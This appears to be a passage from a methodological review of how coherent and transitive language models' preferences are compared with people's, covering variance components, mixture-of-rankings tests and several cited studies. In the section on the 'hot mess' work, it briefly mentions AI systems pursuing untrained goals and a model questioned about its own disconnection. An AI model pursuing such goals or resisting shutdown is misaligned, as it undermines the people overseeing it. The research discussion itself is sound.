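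Ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small in the safety study and in a study of political texts. Adding more items can make this worse, because the ordinary margin of error shrinks while the error from using one judge or one wording stays the same size. The true value then falls outside the margin more often.

The small figures for wording are a useful check on the example of the $50 and the $60, where the correlation of 0.6 was assumed. They also contrast with the moral preferences that reversed when Oh and Demberg relabelled the options. Relabelling changes the answer format, which Messing's wordings all kept the same, and MMLU questions have correct answers that a capable model will find under most wordings. Researchers therefore have to estimate the wording component separately for each kind of question. Messing's equation also has no term for persona, so researchers would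 have to add one before using the equation to decide whether personas behave like different people.

### The same design for people

Variance components for a model mean little without the same components for people. A matched study might ask 40 people the same 30 questions in four sittings at least a week apart, using one wording in two sittings and another in the other two, for a total of 4,800 answers. The model would play 40 personas in four new conversations each, with the same questions and wordings. Since people can remember what they said earlier in a sitting, the model should have access to its earlier answers from that conversation.

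The researcher should also collect 160 conversations without a persona and group them at random into 40 imaginary respondents with four conversations each. Only chance distinguishes these respondents, so their estimated differences in taste should be close to zero. If the estimates are not close to zero, something is wrong with the analysis.

Suppose that the variances came out as follows, in arbitrary units.

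| Source of variation | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences in taste between respondents | 50 | 5 |
| Changes from one sitting or conversation to the next | 30 | 5 |
| Changes of wording | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 85 | 50 |

In total, the model's answers vary a little over half as much as people's, but the components show that they vary for different reasons. These personas would make a poor crowd because they hardly differ in taste. They are more consistent than people from one conversation to the next, as one would expect of a single subject, but wording affects them far more than it does people. The researcher could report all of this without deciding what the model is.

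*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* contains parts of such a design, since it retested both people and models and gave them reworded questionnaires. The models' scores varied more than people's on retesting, and their answers were less consistent across the rewordings. In a third experiment, both people and models played roles. This is a valuable control because a person can also answer as a nurse or a CEO, and a model's persona may have more in common with someone playing a nurse than with a real nurse. But the study assumes that one model should be compared with one person.

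### Whether this rules out comparison

If a model is neither a person nor a population, it may seem that nothing is left to compare with people, and Lin comes close to saying so. Lin's review says that giving models human tests and asking whether the results match is the wrong starting point, and recommends developing measures designed for computers. Before anyone compares average scores, Lin's workflow for psychologists also requires evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that a given answer indicates the same level of a trait in a model as in a person. For example, a model that picks 4 out of 5 for "I worry about the future" may not be reporting any worry.

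Testing for coherence avoids much of this difficulty. A researcher can tell whether someone who chose A over B and B over C also chose C over A without knowing what the choices felt like or whether a rating of 4 means the same to everyone. Economists have applied the same test to rats and pigeons. The respondent must understand the question, so a model that misreads the prices may fail GARP for reasons unrelated to its preferences. A researcher can check for this by asking the model what each basket costs.

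The ant experiments are a helpful precedent, because Sasaki and Pratt could compare a colony with a single ant without first settling whether a colony is an individual. Their task was easier in one respect, because a colony lives in one place and anyone can see which ants belong to it. A researcher studying a model has to state how she grouped its answers and show the results under other groupings. For example, if she assembles 90 shoppers from a model's baskets and between 0 and 30 of them violate GARP, depending on how the baskets are paired, she can publish that range next to the figure for people.

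A researcher can also compare a model with people without grouping, provided her conclusion is about totals. If 60 per cent of the model's answers and 60 per cent of people's answers are "today", that may be enough for a company to forecast total demand.

Psychologists have repeatedly tested the assumption that each person can be treated as one subject. A defender of the one-subject view might therefore be wrong to complain of a double standard on the grounds that nobody asks a psychologist to prove this for each volunteer. Lin reports that scores on one widely used personality questionnaire correlated at between 0.76 and 0.84 when the same people took it again eight weeks later. Further evidence comes from Clithero's volunteers, who mostly gave the same answer about a snack ten times out of ten. A model's personas could pass similar tests, and if they did, a researcher would be entitled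 to treat them as respondents.

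## Do a model's answers come from one ranking or several?

A researcher can ask how many rankings are needed to explain a model's choice shares before deciding what counts as a respondent. On one account, the model has a single ranking and sometimes departs from it by mistake. On the other, its answers come from a mixture of several consistent rankings, and each answer follows one of them, drawn with fixed probabilities. Psychologists developed both accounts to explain people's choices.

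Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), illustrate the difference with a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. Her usual choices could not form this cycle if she had one ranking and followed it more often than not. She always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Each building gives her a consistent ranking, and the three rankings together are the ones in Condorcet's paradox.

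Another student's adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 per cent of the time. One ranking with errors can explain these choices, but a set of teaching buildings, each with its own error-free ranking, can't, because the shares break the triangle inequality. With any such set, the adviser would pick the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80 per cent of the time.

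One ranking with errors implies weak stochastic transitivity, or strong stochastic transitivity if no pair is harder to compare than another. A mixture of rankings implies the triangle inequality. With up to five options, any shares that satisfy the triangle inequality could have come from a mixture, but with more options the shares must also meet other conditions.

### People who seem to choose in circles

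In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to find people whose preferences really are circular. He used five gambles, the first of which offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the others added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Tversky showed the chances as slices of a wheel, on which a difference of 1/24 is hard to see. Someone who ignores that difference will choose the larger prize from any two neighbouring gambles. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles is obvious, so the same person may prefer the last to the first, which makes their preferences circular.

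Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most prone to this pattern, and asked each of them about every pair 20 times, with other questions in between. He reported that some violated weak stochastic transitivity and argued that inconsistency alone could not explain such violations. Hundreds of later papers cited the result. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found that only one of the violations was significant under the correct statistical test, but few researchers noticed.

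Regenwetter and colleagues made the more basic objection that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity is not evidence of a circular preference. The adviser, for example, violates it without ever having a circular preference. Regenwetter's team instead tested whether the choices of each of Tversky's eight volunteers fit a mixture of rankings. Six had shares that broke at least one triangle inequality, but only one volunteer's violations were statistically significant.

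They also ran the experiment again with 18 students and no screening. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of gambles: Tversky's with updated prizes, a set with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Of the 54 sets of answers, two differed significantly from what a mixture allows, and both came from the same student. Chance alone would produce two or three such sets. The test rejected about 77 per cent of simulated data sets whose true shares did not fit a mixture, so it could detect such violations.

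Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for circular preferences is thin, but thinks the triangle inequality is too weak a test, because people who choose in opposite circles can satisfy it, as the snack example showed. Birnbaum's best case is one of the 18 students, who chose C over B 80 per cent of the time, D over C 85 per cent, E over D 90 per cent, and B over E 80 per cent. The mixture test did not reject this student's data, but in 12 of the 20 rounds the student gave all four of these answers, which form a circle. If every answer were an independent draw from consistent rankings, the chance of the full circle in any one round would be at most (3/4)⁴, or about 32 per cent, and 12 such rounds would be very unlikely. Birnbaum allows that this may still be luck, because there were five ways to pick four gambles out of five.

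Other researchers find more circles. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and report that many individuals violate weak stochastic transitivity in a predictable way. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries for which a circle can be the most common pattern. They drew on a paradox that three dice can illustrate. Die A has 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each five times in nine. Anyone who always picks the die more likely to win from each pair has a reason for every choice but still chooses in a circle.

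For ordinary gambles, though, consistent rankings explain nearly everyone's answers. Birnbaum thinks most of the 18 students had a single ranking and made some errors, and Regenwetter and colleagues show that a mixture of rankings also fits the students' answers. If a language model's choice shares fit neither account, the model is less coherent than most of these students appear to be.

### Llama models and Tversky's gambles

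*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on gambles of this kind. Half were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and half had further training for chat or following instructions. The researchers used five sets of five gambles, three of them based on Tversky's, and six formats, with the chance of winning written as "7/24" or "29.17%", for example. They gave each model every pair in both orders with ten seeds, which produced 20 answers per pair in each format and 60,000 in all.

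For every combination of model, gamble set and format, the researchers computed two Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. One factor tested weak stochastic transitivity and the other tested a mixture of rankings, each against the hypothesis that any shares are possible. The researchers counted a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for the account being tested and a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it.

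Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were below 0.316, ten for the mixture and one for weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from models with chat or instruction training, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred in the format that combined percentages with dollar signs. In most cases the mixture had a higher Bayes factor than weak stochastic transitivity.

A model that tossed coins would produce the same result, so that result doesn't by itself show that a model has several rankings. When the data fit a hypothesis, its Bayes factor is higher the more possibilities it rules out. With five options, about 12 per cent of all possible sets of shares satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and about 5 per cent fit a mixture of rankings. A coin-tosser's shares are all close to one half, and these fit a mixture easily because an even mixture of every ranking gives exactly one half for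 each pair. If all sets of shares are equally likely beforehand, 20 evenly divided answers per pair give the mixture a Bayes factor of nearly 20. The same answers give weak stochastic transitivity a Bayes factor of 1, because it depends on which side of one half each share falls, and evenly divided answers don't show which side that is.

A model that always picked "Gamble 1" would have the same effect, since Song and colleagues pooled the answers from both orders. Base models, which consistently favoured the mixture, are the most likely to answer in such ways. Some of them rambled until the researchers restricted every model to a one-token answer. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that any of the models had several rankings, though it is good evidence that circles were rare in their pooled choices.

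### Fifty jokes and fifty isotopes

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues more directly for several rankings. The researchers gave seven open models four tasks, each with 50 items, or 1,225 pairs. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, the larger of two American cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers presented every pair in four wordings and both orders, labelled the items with random letters, and sampled answers repeatedly for each of the eight combinations of wording and order.

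Their first test measures how far the shares fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B with a share of 0.8, B beats C with 0.7, and A beats C with only 0.6, the shortfall is 0.2. To see how much shortfall chance would produce, they ordered the items by their average share of wins and fitted a curve that predicts the share for each pair from the gap between the two items' averages. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

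Pooling the wordings and orders could have caused the excess shortfall, as pooling Condorcet's camps causes a circle. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test within each of the eight conditions, and the excess shortfall remained. In a typical condition it averaged 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is too small to matter in practice.

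The paper concludes that no single ranking, however noisy, can explain the choices, but its test rules out only a ranking whose errors depend solely on the distance between two items. A single ranking can also violate strong stochastic transitivity if some pairs are harder to compare than others. A circle, like GPT-OSS 20B's, rules out that kind of ranking too, but the main statistic does not separate circles from milder violations.

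Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture. In their version, each answer follows one of up to five sets of scores, called components, and the component itself leaves room for error. If θ is an item's score in component k, the probability of choosing item i over item j is

p = α/2 + (1 − α) · 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)),

where α is the share of answers that are coin tosses. The number of components in use is measured by an effective count. Two equally common components count as 2, while a 90/10 split counts as about 1.4.

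| | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| People | 2.6 | | | |

\* The fitting procedure did not settle properly.

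The counts near 5 are less reliable than the others. When the researchers simulated data with a known number of components, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

A mixture with more components always fits the same data at least as well, so Chawla and colleagues also tested how well the mixture predicted answers it had not been fitted to. They hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture to the rest, predicted the hidden shares, and repeated this for each fifth. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single set of scores. The gains were largest for half-lives and car dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and cities, even though the fitted mixtures had several components for most models on both of those tasks.

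In eight of the 28 combinations in the table, the mixture used only one component, although the first test had found excess shortfall in all eight. Something other than multiple rankings must explain the violations there, perhaps that some pairs are hard to compare.

In the car dilemmas, the components of human choices and of one model's choices are easy to interpret. About 59 per cent of human choices followed a component that protects children and pregnant women, and 26 per cent followed one that protects doctors, executives and people who obey the traffic signal. Gemma 4 31B had a single component, which resembled the more common human one. Gemma 3 12B had two, which matched neither of the human components.

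City populations have only one correct ranking, so multiple components need a different interpretation here. DeepSeek-R1 14B had three. Two of them, with 41 per cent of the weight between them, ranked Denver third among the 50 cities, while the largest component ranked it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. A component can evidently be a persistent mistake about one city, so finding several components on a moral question does not show that a model has several moral outlooks.

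### Seven moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both accounts without pooling. The options were violations of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. A model read two one-sentence stories, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and an American ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of Americans, and chose the morally worse one. The researchers used six sets of stories, from the most to the least severe, and presented each set in both orders.

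They told the models to reply with "1" or "2" and read the probability of each number instead of sampling answers. This gave an exact probability for each of the 21 pairs of principles. Each of five models produced 12 such sets of 21 probabilities, for 60 sets in all.

The researchers applied three tests to each set. The lenient one-ranking test is weak stochastic transitivity. The strict one requires a single ranking in which the higher-ranked principle of every pair is chosen with a probability of at least 0.9. The mixture test checks whether any combination of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles could give exactly the probabilities in the set.

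| | One ranking, lenient | One ranking, strict | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All sets | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Average of each model's 12 sets | 4 of 5 models | 0 of 5 models | 4 of 5 models |

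All 13 sets that fit a mixture of rankings also passed the lenient one-ranking test, so no set required several rankings to explain it. Another 23 sets fit one ranking but no mixture, and 24 fit neither.

The mixture test is very demanding when a model is decisive. If a model picks A over B with probability 0.999, B over C with 0.999, and A over C with 0.99, it is more consistent than most people but still fails, because a mixture of rankings would pick A over C with probability at least 0.998. Two of GPT-5.2's sets passed the strict one-ranking test and failed the mixture test, so their failure doesn't indicate disorder. Wasson and colleagues report only passes and failures, so we can't tell how many other sets failed narrowly.

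The 24 sets that failed both tests have a more serious problem, since they contain circles. Reversing the order of the stories also changed the ranking, or which principles formed circles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In Grok's fourth set, the reversal moved physical care from the worst violation to the second least bad.

### Pooling and the three results

Song and colleagues and Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture usually did well, while Wasson and colleagues found that it usually failed. Much of the difference probably comes from pooling. If two sets of shares each fit a mixture, their average does too, because the two mixtures combine into a larger one. The average can also fit a mixture when the individual sets don't. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fit both a mixture and a single ranking. Gemini was one of the four, although none of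 its 12 sets had fit a mixture.

Gemini's rankings suggest how this happened. In its fifth set, the order of the seven principles nearly reversed when the stories swapped places, as it would if position mattered more than content. If a model picks a story with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, the average is one half, and shares near one half always fit a mixture of rankings. Song and colleagues pooled both orders, and Chawla and colleagues pooled both orders and all four wordings to fit their mixtures.

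Wasson and colleagues also test whether a mixture fits exactly, while Chawla and colleagues test whether it predicts better than one set of scores. A mixture can easily predict better without fitting exactly. Any shares that Chawla and colleagues' formula can produce would pass Wasson and colleagues' mixture test, because the formula gives the same probabilities as adding a random amount to every item's score and choosing the higher total. Each draw of the random amounts puts all the items in one consistent order. If a model's true probabilities fail the exact test, the formula can only approximate them.

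With the wording and order fixed, two of the studies can be compared on equal terms, and they largely agree. Chawla and colleagues found that one ranking with simple errors does not fit, and Wasson and colleagues found circles in two sets out of five. Neither result shows that answers to a fixed prompt come from several rankings. The evidence for several rankings is strongest for pooled answers, where the wording or order may select the ranking.

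More reasoning before answering might change whether a model's answers come from one ranking or several. Wasson and colleagues switched off reasoning in all five models, because a model's first token comes before any reasoning. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues in which models that used additional reasoning tokens followed the axioms of rational choice much more closely. But reasoning doesn't guarantee one simple ranking, since DeepSeek-R1 14B reasons before it answers and had more components on the car dilemmas than any other model.

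### A crowd or a changeable individual

Even a perfect fit to a mixture of rankings would not show whose rankings they are. The adviser who teaches in three buildings would produce the same shares as three advisers who each stayed in one building, provided that the student met each of the three equally often. Regenwetter and colleagues state that each draw from the mixture may be a new person or the same person in a new state of mind. For a language model, the draw might be a persona, a wording or a conversation. A good fit therefore equally supports the view that a model is a crowd and the view that it is one subject with changing moods.

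*Testing Transitivity* lists four possible explanations for an apparent violation of transitivity: random error, changing preferences, differences between individuals, and truly circular preferences. To tell them apart, researchers need to know which answers came from the same person. Birnbaum illustrates this with an experiment in which 327 people made each choice between two gambles twice. On one pair, 221 people chose the safer gamble the first time and 212 the second time. If every answer had been an independent draw from the same mixture of preferences, about 143 people would have chosen it both times. In fact 181 did, so people differed in ways that lasted at least from one answer to the next.

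Grouping a person's choices by time can reveal changes in their preferences. Birnbaum compared the 20 rounds of choices made by each of the 18 students in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment. For 15 of the students, rounds further apart tended to agree less, which suggests that their preferences drifted during the experiment. In another study, a few people followed one ranking perfectly for two or more rounds and later followed the opposite ranking just as perfectly. If all their rounds were pooled, each person's choices would look like those of a group split between two rankings.

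A model that starts every conversation afresh cannot drift from one conversation to the next, so the researcher has to create the groups herself. If the model's pooled shares match the adviser's, she could assign it 30 personas, hold several new conversations with each persona using several wordings, and ask about all three pairs in every conversation.

| What the grouped answers look like | What it suggests |
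|---|---|
| Each persona keeps its own ranking across conversations and wordings | A crowd of fixed characters |
| Each conversation follows one ranking, but the same persona follows different rankings in different conversations | A changeable individual |
| The ranking depends on the wording, whichever persona answers | Wordings that select the ranking |
| Many single conversations contain circles | No ranking behind the answers |

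A few circles would be compatible with a single ranking, because consistent respondents make mistakes. To estimate how many to expect, Birnbaum has people answer the same question twice in a round. If the error rate is e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so answers that differ 18 per cent of the time imply an error rate of 10 per cent. With that error rate on each of three questions, a respondent with one fixed ranking would still choose in a circle in 9 per cent of conversations. But a model may copy its first answer, so the researcher should place the repeated question well apart from the original.

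When a model answers each question in a separate conversation without reasoning, answers to the same prompt differ only because of the final random draw, so there is no mood or state of mind to group them by. A mixture of rankings then only summarizes the share of each answer. If the model reasons first, its reasoning may show what one answer has in common with another. Chawla and colleagues suggest sorting the reasoning texts by topic, which could show whether the answers that protect children also appeal to vulnerability.

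They could run a simpler check on the data they already have. Two of their four wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes. If one component accounts for most of the answers with a role and another for most of those without, the prompts explain the two rankings. If both components are equally common under every wording and order, the prompts do not explain them, and they could then ask for several judgements in each conversation and check whether the same component accounts for all of them.

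## How the choice of unit changes the verdict on capability and coherence

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people or a language model choose more coherently among three options, A, B and C. Her volunteers form three equal groups, which hold Condorcet's three rankings (ABC, BCA and CAB). The model answers each question independently, and each answer follows the ranking ABC with a probability of 0.75. She asks every volunteer about all three pairs, and asks the model the same questions in each of many runs.

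None of the volunteers choose in a circle, but the model does in some runs. It picks A over B, B over C and C over A in about 14.1 per cent of runs (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25), and the opposite circle in about 4.7 per cent (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75). In total, 18.75 per cent of the runs are circular, not much better than the 25 per cent for coin tosses.

Pooling the answers reverses the result. The model favours A over B, B over C and A over C, each in three-quarters of its answers, which satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity. The volunteers' pooled answers form Condorcet's cycle, so their majority preferences are intransitive.

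| People | Model | More coherent |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time: no circles | One run at a time: 18.75% circles | People |
| Pooled: a circle | Pooled: A, B, C | Model |
| One at a time: no circles | Pooled: A, B, C | Neither |
| Pooled: a circle | One run at a time: 81.25% follow a ranking | Model |

The people and the model are the same in every row. The first two rows each compare them at the same level, but the verdicts differ because one row compares individuals and the other compares totals. The last two rows compare individuals with totals. Even the 18.75 per cent depends on how the researcher groups the answers into runs, and other groupings of the same answers would give a rate of circles anywhere from zero to 50 per cent.

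### Comparisons that mix the levels

Chen and colleagues' coherence scores belong in the first row, because they scored each run of GPT-3.5 the same way as each person. Sauter and Schirmer's study of context is closer to the last row, because they compared each model with their volunteers pooled together.

Wasson and colleagues' results show how easily a comparison can end up in the third row. The four models whose 12 sets of moral choices averaged out to a ranking all placed violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, as most people had in an earlier study of the same principles. This agreement is not enough to conclude that these models share most people's moral priorities, because for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the model's separate sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact.

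The comparison may be fair, because researchers can estimate a person's choice probabilities only by combining repeated trials, so the human rankings also involve some averaging. To match the level of averaging, a researcher would average each person's answers over the same stories and orders used for the model, then check how often a person's average ranking appears in none of that person's separate sets.

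### A survey of hot messes

Some arguments about the danger of AI assume that a very intelligent system would consistently pursue one goal, which might be the wrong one. In a blog post, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned whether such a system would be consistent and proposed the "hot mess theory", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

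He asked 14 scientists he knew to help test the theory. Four of them drew up lists of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations, 60 entities in all. Five raters then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Those six judged coherence by how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a "hot mess". Among living creatures, organisations and models alike, the raters judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent.

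The survey put individuals and groups on one scale and left raters to decide how to compare them. At least one rater placed every organisation above every individual person in intelligence, reasoning that organisations are made up of people. Rating a company's coherence means rating many people as a whole rather than one person. For models, raters were instructed to consider behaviour on "downstream tasks", which covers every use of the model by anybody. A rater who thinks of a chatbot's answers to millions of users is judging something more like a company than like a person.

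The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein averaged their rankings. The trend was larger than the error bars, but the average is hard to interpret because the raters may have understood the question differently. He also points out that an entity can look incoherent because observers don't understand its plans. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but could seem less so because people can explain less of what crows do.

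### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

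error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

The score for a set of tasks is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

In the coding task, a model tries to fix a bug in a program, and each automatic test of the result counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). Error incoherence on a single test is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, the pass rate.

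| Passes the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times in 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Besides the coding task, they used science questions, the MMLU exam, and questions about an AI's attitudes, such as those toward its own survival. They repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, and its choice switched between the two options on almost every attempt. However, they picked that example because its variance was unusually high.

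Their most robust finding is that error incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Harder tasks tend to take longer, but difficulty does not fully explain the result. For each science question, they compared attempts with more reasoning than the median to those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had much higher error incoherence.

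The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error incoherence on easy exam questions, but on the hardest questions error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, in a noisy trend. The researchers also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as these models grew, so the larger ones had higher error incoherence.

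No person took these tests, so the comparison with people still rests on the survey. The result would also depend on whether the unit is an individual or a group. Suppose 30 doctors read the same scan, and 20 would always diagnose it correctly while ten would always make the same mistake. If their diagnoses are treated as 30 answers from one respondent, the error is 1/3 and the variance is 2/9, so the error incoherence is 2/3. But each of the ten doctors who are wrong has an error incoherence of 0 when measured individually.

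### The dispute over the word

Critics objected that people ordinarily mean something else by incoherence. A program that gives the same wrong answer to everything gets a perfect score, while an excellent model gets the worst score if its few mistakes are random. The measure also doesn't capture whether answers to different questions fit together. Suppose the correct ranking is A, B, C, and a model always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. These choices are circular, but the model's only error, picking C over A, is the same on each attempt, so its error incoherence is 0.

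The critics also thought that the paper overemphasized the cases where larger models scored worse, and that experiments like these provide little evidence about a future AI far more capable than people.

Hägele and colleagues conceded that the name of their measure had confused readers. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, uses "incoherence", and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In a revised blog post, they describe the measure's relationship with intelligence as inconsistent and explain that they wanted to separate the kind of errors a model makes from how often it makes them.

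One of the researchers defended the measure itself. He argued that AI companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but do little to control how that error divides into bias and variance, so trends in that division may help predict the kind of failures that remain. If those failures are mostly variance, a model that pursues a goal it wasn't trained to pursue is less likely to pursue the same one across copies and over time.

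This is a reasonable defence of measuring how errors vary, but it does not support the broader claim that more intelligent systems have less coherent preferences. A model's preferences could become more consistent while a growing share of its remaining errors was random. The measure also requires a correct answer, which questions of preference usually don't have.

### Preferences and scale

Mazeika and colleagues studied preferences directly and found that coherence rises with scale. In more capable models, the fitted utility functions predicted held-out answers better. The probability that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle also fell, to below 1 per cent for the largest models.

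Each of their choice shares pools 20 answers, so what an analyst can infer about individual answers from a low rate of circles depends on how she calculates that rate from the shares. If she draws single answers from the shares, the model that follows the order A, B, C with probability 0.75 still produces circles 18.75 per cent of the time. If she first takes the majority of 20 answers for each pair, splitting ties at random, the rate drops to about 0.9 per cent. Comparing such a rate with a human one requires the same calculation for both.

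A later study, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), found the same trend with much less averaging. Twenty models chose which of two questions to answer, and then answered it. Each model made one choice for each of 900 pairs, in a random order. More capable models produced fewer circles (a correlation of −0.67). With one answer per pair, a habit of picking whichever option comes first is counted as inconsistency, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' method counts it as indifference. Such habits seem to explain part of the trend, which weakened when Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong position bias.

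Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute the link with scale. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions, from the least to the most desirable. A ladder about curing a disease might run from a mild illness to a fatal one. They removed ladders whose order was open to doubt, which left 100, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements.

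If a model prefers a cure for a serious illness to some other outcome, it should prefer a cure for a fatal illness to that outcome at least as often. For each ladder and comparison statement, the researchers calculated how often each of the ladder's seven versions won against the statement. The model passed if the win rate never fell from one version to the next. The average pass rate over 16 model configurations was 59.5 per cent.

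| Pass rate | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model scored lower than the medium-sized one, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0 per cent. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a great deal, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

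When the models had to choose between two versions of the same outcome on a ladder, they picked the more desirable one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. The failures therefore conflict with the models' own direct choices and are unlikely to come from badly written ladders.

Even so, this test is much stricter than counting circles. If the win rate falls from 0.9 to 0.8 between one version and the next, the model fails, but both versions still beat the other statement, so no circle exists. This violates strong stochastic transitivity but not weak stochastic transitivity. A model could therefore have almost no circles among its majority answers, as Mazeika and colleagues' result suggests for the largest models, and still fail a large share of the ladder tests.

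A flat win rate also passes, because it never falls. This happens, for example, when the other statement beats all seven versions every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average win rates were notably flat, and only about 60 per cent of its results showed a statistically significant trend along the ladder. Some of its success may have come from comparison statements that were so much better or worse than the ladders that moving up a step made no difference.

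Ajayi and colleagues also averaged over 20 answers, ten in each order, but at temperature 0. The ten answers in one order should be nearly identical, so the 20 probably provide little more information than two would, one in each order. Random dips are less likely than at temperature 1, but any effect of the order can change the win rate a lot. If a model prefers one version in both orders and the next version in only one, the win rate falls from 1 to 0.5.

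The evidence favours Mazeika and colleagues on the general trend, since two studies with about 20 models each found fewer circles in more capable models. The ladder test shows that this trend is a poor guide to how any two particular models compare, and that a model with few circles can still be quite inconsistent in finer ways.

### Choosing a unit for a purpose

A patient who asks a hospital's AI assistant a question gets one answer, to one wording, with the options in one order. For that use, researchers should test single answers under the conditions users will meet and compare them with single answers from individual people. Averaging over both orders would hide the effect of order on the answer the patient gets. Mazeika and colleagues may be right that GPT-4o's habit of answering "A" expresses indifference, but a patient who sees only one order will take the answer as a recommendation.

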